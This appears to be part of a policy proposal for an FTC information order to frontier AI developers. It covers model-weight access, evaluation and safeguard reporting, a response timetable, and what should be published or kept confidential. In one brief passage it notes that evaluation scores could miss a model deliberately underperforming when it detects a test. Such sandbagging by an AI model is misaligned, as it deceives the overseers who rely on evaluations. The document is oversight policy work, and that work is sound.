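7. Access to model weights. State how many people could copy the weights of your most capable model, including people at other companies, and list the security weaknesses you have known about for more than 30 days without repairing. Access lists and security audits hold these facts. A certificate of compliance with a general security standard would be a truthful answer, but the auditor may never have looked at the weights.
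8. A new test. Run the enclosed test on your most capable model with its safeguards off, and report the result. No existing document would answer this. A company could follow the instructions and still get a low score by giving the model too little time or poor tools.

### Which specifications the FTC could defend

In an earlier resolution on AI investigations, the FTC listed fraud, deception, privacy infringements and control of essential inputs among the problems AI can cause. The specifications fit some of these concerns better than others.

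| Specification | Market reason | Could the FTC defend it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incidents | Harm to account holders; claims about security | Yes, though less easily for events confined to a laboratory |
| 2. Internal use | A lead that rivals cannot close | Probably, for effects on competition; a statute would be safer for loss of control |
| 3. Evaluation results | Claims about the safety of products | Yes for released models; doubtful for a model the company will never sell |
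| 4. Tests not run | Claims about testing that omit important facts | Yes for released models |
| 5. Safeguard changes | Safety of products on sale | Yes |
| 6. Authority to stop a release | How a company manages risks to customers | Yes |
| 7. Access to weights | Partners copying research; claims about security | Probably for partners; a statute would be safer for theft by spies or criminals |
| 8. A new test | Reliable comparison of products | No, this needs a new statute |

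Section 6(b) covers only written answers, so the FTC should remove the new test from the order and invite companies to run it voluntarily. If the order required the test, companies could easily challenge that requirement in court.

Questions about spying and stolen model weights would fit better under the Defense Production Act, but Congress has to renew it every few years. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a robust system for overseeing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. A short statute could remove the need for an information order to have a market reason, let an agency require specified tests, and let the FTC share the answers with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

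### A timetable in days

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The FTC delivers the orders and publishes their text and the names of the respondents |
| 14 | Deadline for each company to speak to staff and identify answers it does not hold |
| 20 | Last day to ask the FTC to limit or quash the order |
| 21 | First batch: incidents and near misses the company already knows about |
| 45 | Results of a full search for incidents; internal use; authority to stop a release |
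| 60 | Evaluation results and tests not run |
| 75 | Safeguard changes and access to weights |
| 30–100 | Follow-up questions to individual companies |
| 105 | Companies receive the draft public summary and have ten days to object |
| 120 | Interim public summary |
| 180 | Confidential technical annex |
| 365 | Companies answer the questions on incidents and evaluations again |

A 21-day deadline for known incidents is tight but reasonable, since Anthropic found and published its first three incidents in a week. A company that objects to the question about weights should still have to answer the question about incidents on time. Follow-up questions would not affect the ten-person count, because staff would be asking the same nine respondents about their own answers.

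The later dates are optimistic. Companies in the partnerships study were still supplying information after eight months, or around day 240 on this timetable. The FTC should publish its interim summary on day 120 using the answers it has received by then, and state how many companies have yet to answer each question.

There is a precedent for repeating the order every year. FTC staff mention in their report on the partnerships that the agency's studies of the tobacco industry have spanned decades. After the first year, the FTC could also replace a respondent that had fallen behind with a newer developer, without the newcomer counting as a tenth respondent.

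### What to publish and what to keep secret

Some material should never reach the FTC. Under the chatbot order, companies must leave sexually explicit images out of their answers and speak to staff before submitting a document that contains any. The same approach would suit instructions for making a pathogen or working code for an attack. The company would remove them, describe what it had removed, and keep the original document.

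The company should also send a hash of each original, a short code computed from the file's contents. The FTC required hashes in 2024 to identify duplicate files, and suggested the SHA-1 and MD5 methods. If the order required a more secure method, an official who later visited the company could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the file.

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential annex | Stays at the company |
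|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Number by type; typical delay before anyone noticed | Dates, models, systems entered and staff decisions | Attack code and stolen passwords |
| Evaluations | How many developers released a model before finishing a planned test | Scores and thresholds for each model | Dangerous questions and answers |
| Safeguards | How many developers weakened one shortly before a release | Refusal rates before and after each change | Methods that still defeat a safeguard |
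| Model weights | Common weaknesses, once repaired | Number of people with access; partners' rights | The weights, and details of unrepaired weaknesses |

The public summary might include a sentence like "Five of seven developers released a model before finishing a test they had planned." (The numbers are invented.) Legislators would learn that the problem is common without seeing any company's scores.

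Totals need more care because they can reveal a single developer's figure. If the FTC published the combined number of near misses at two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Adding a third developer prevents this, unless some of the three have already published their figures. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs, for example, anyone could work out Google's from a total for all three. Each published total should therefore include at least three developers whose own figures are secret.

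The confidential annex would go to the commissioners and the study's technical advisers, and congressional committees could ask for it. It should name companies and models, because officials cannot act on a warning without knowing which ones it concerns.

### What the order could not discover

Even complete and honest answers would leave out anything that nobody at the company had noticed or recorded. For example, if a manager cancelled a test in conversation, the FTC could find out only through testimony, which a 6(b) order cannot provide.

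The scores would not show whether a model performed below its ability because it detected signs of a test, or what it could do with better tools. The FTC would also learn nothing directly about developers outside the nine, including all Chinese developers.

A model that began training on day 130 would not appear in the public summary and probably not in the annex. The developer might use it internally for months before the next annual answers. The FTC could try to require an update whenever a company began using a more capable model, but a company could reasonably argue that only Congress should create a permanent duty.
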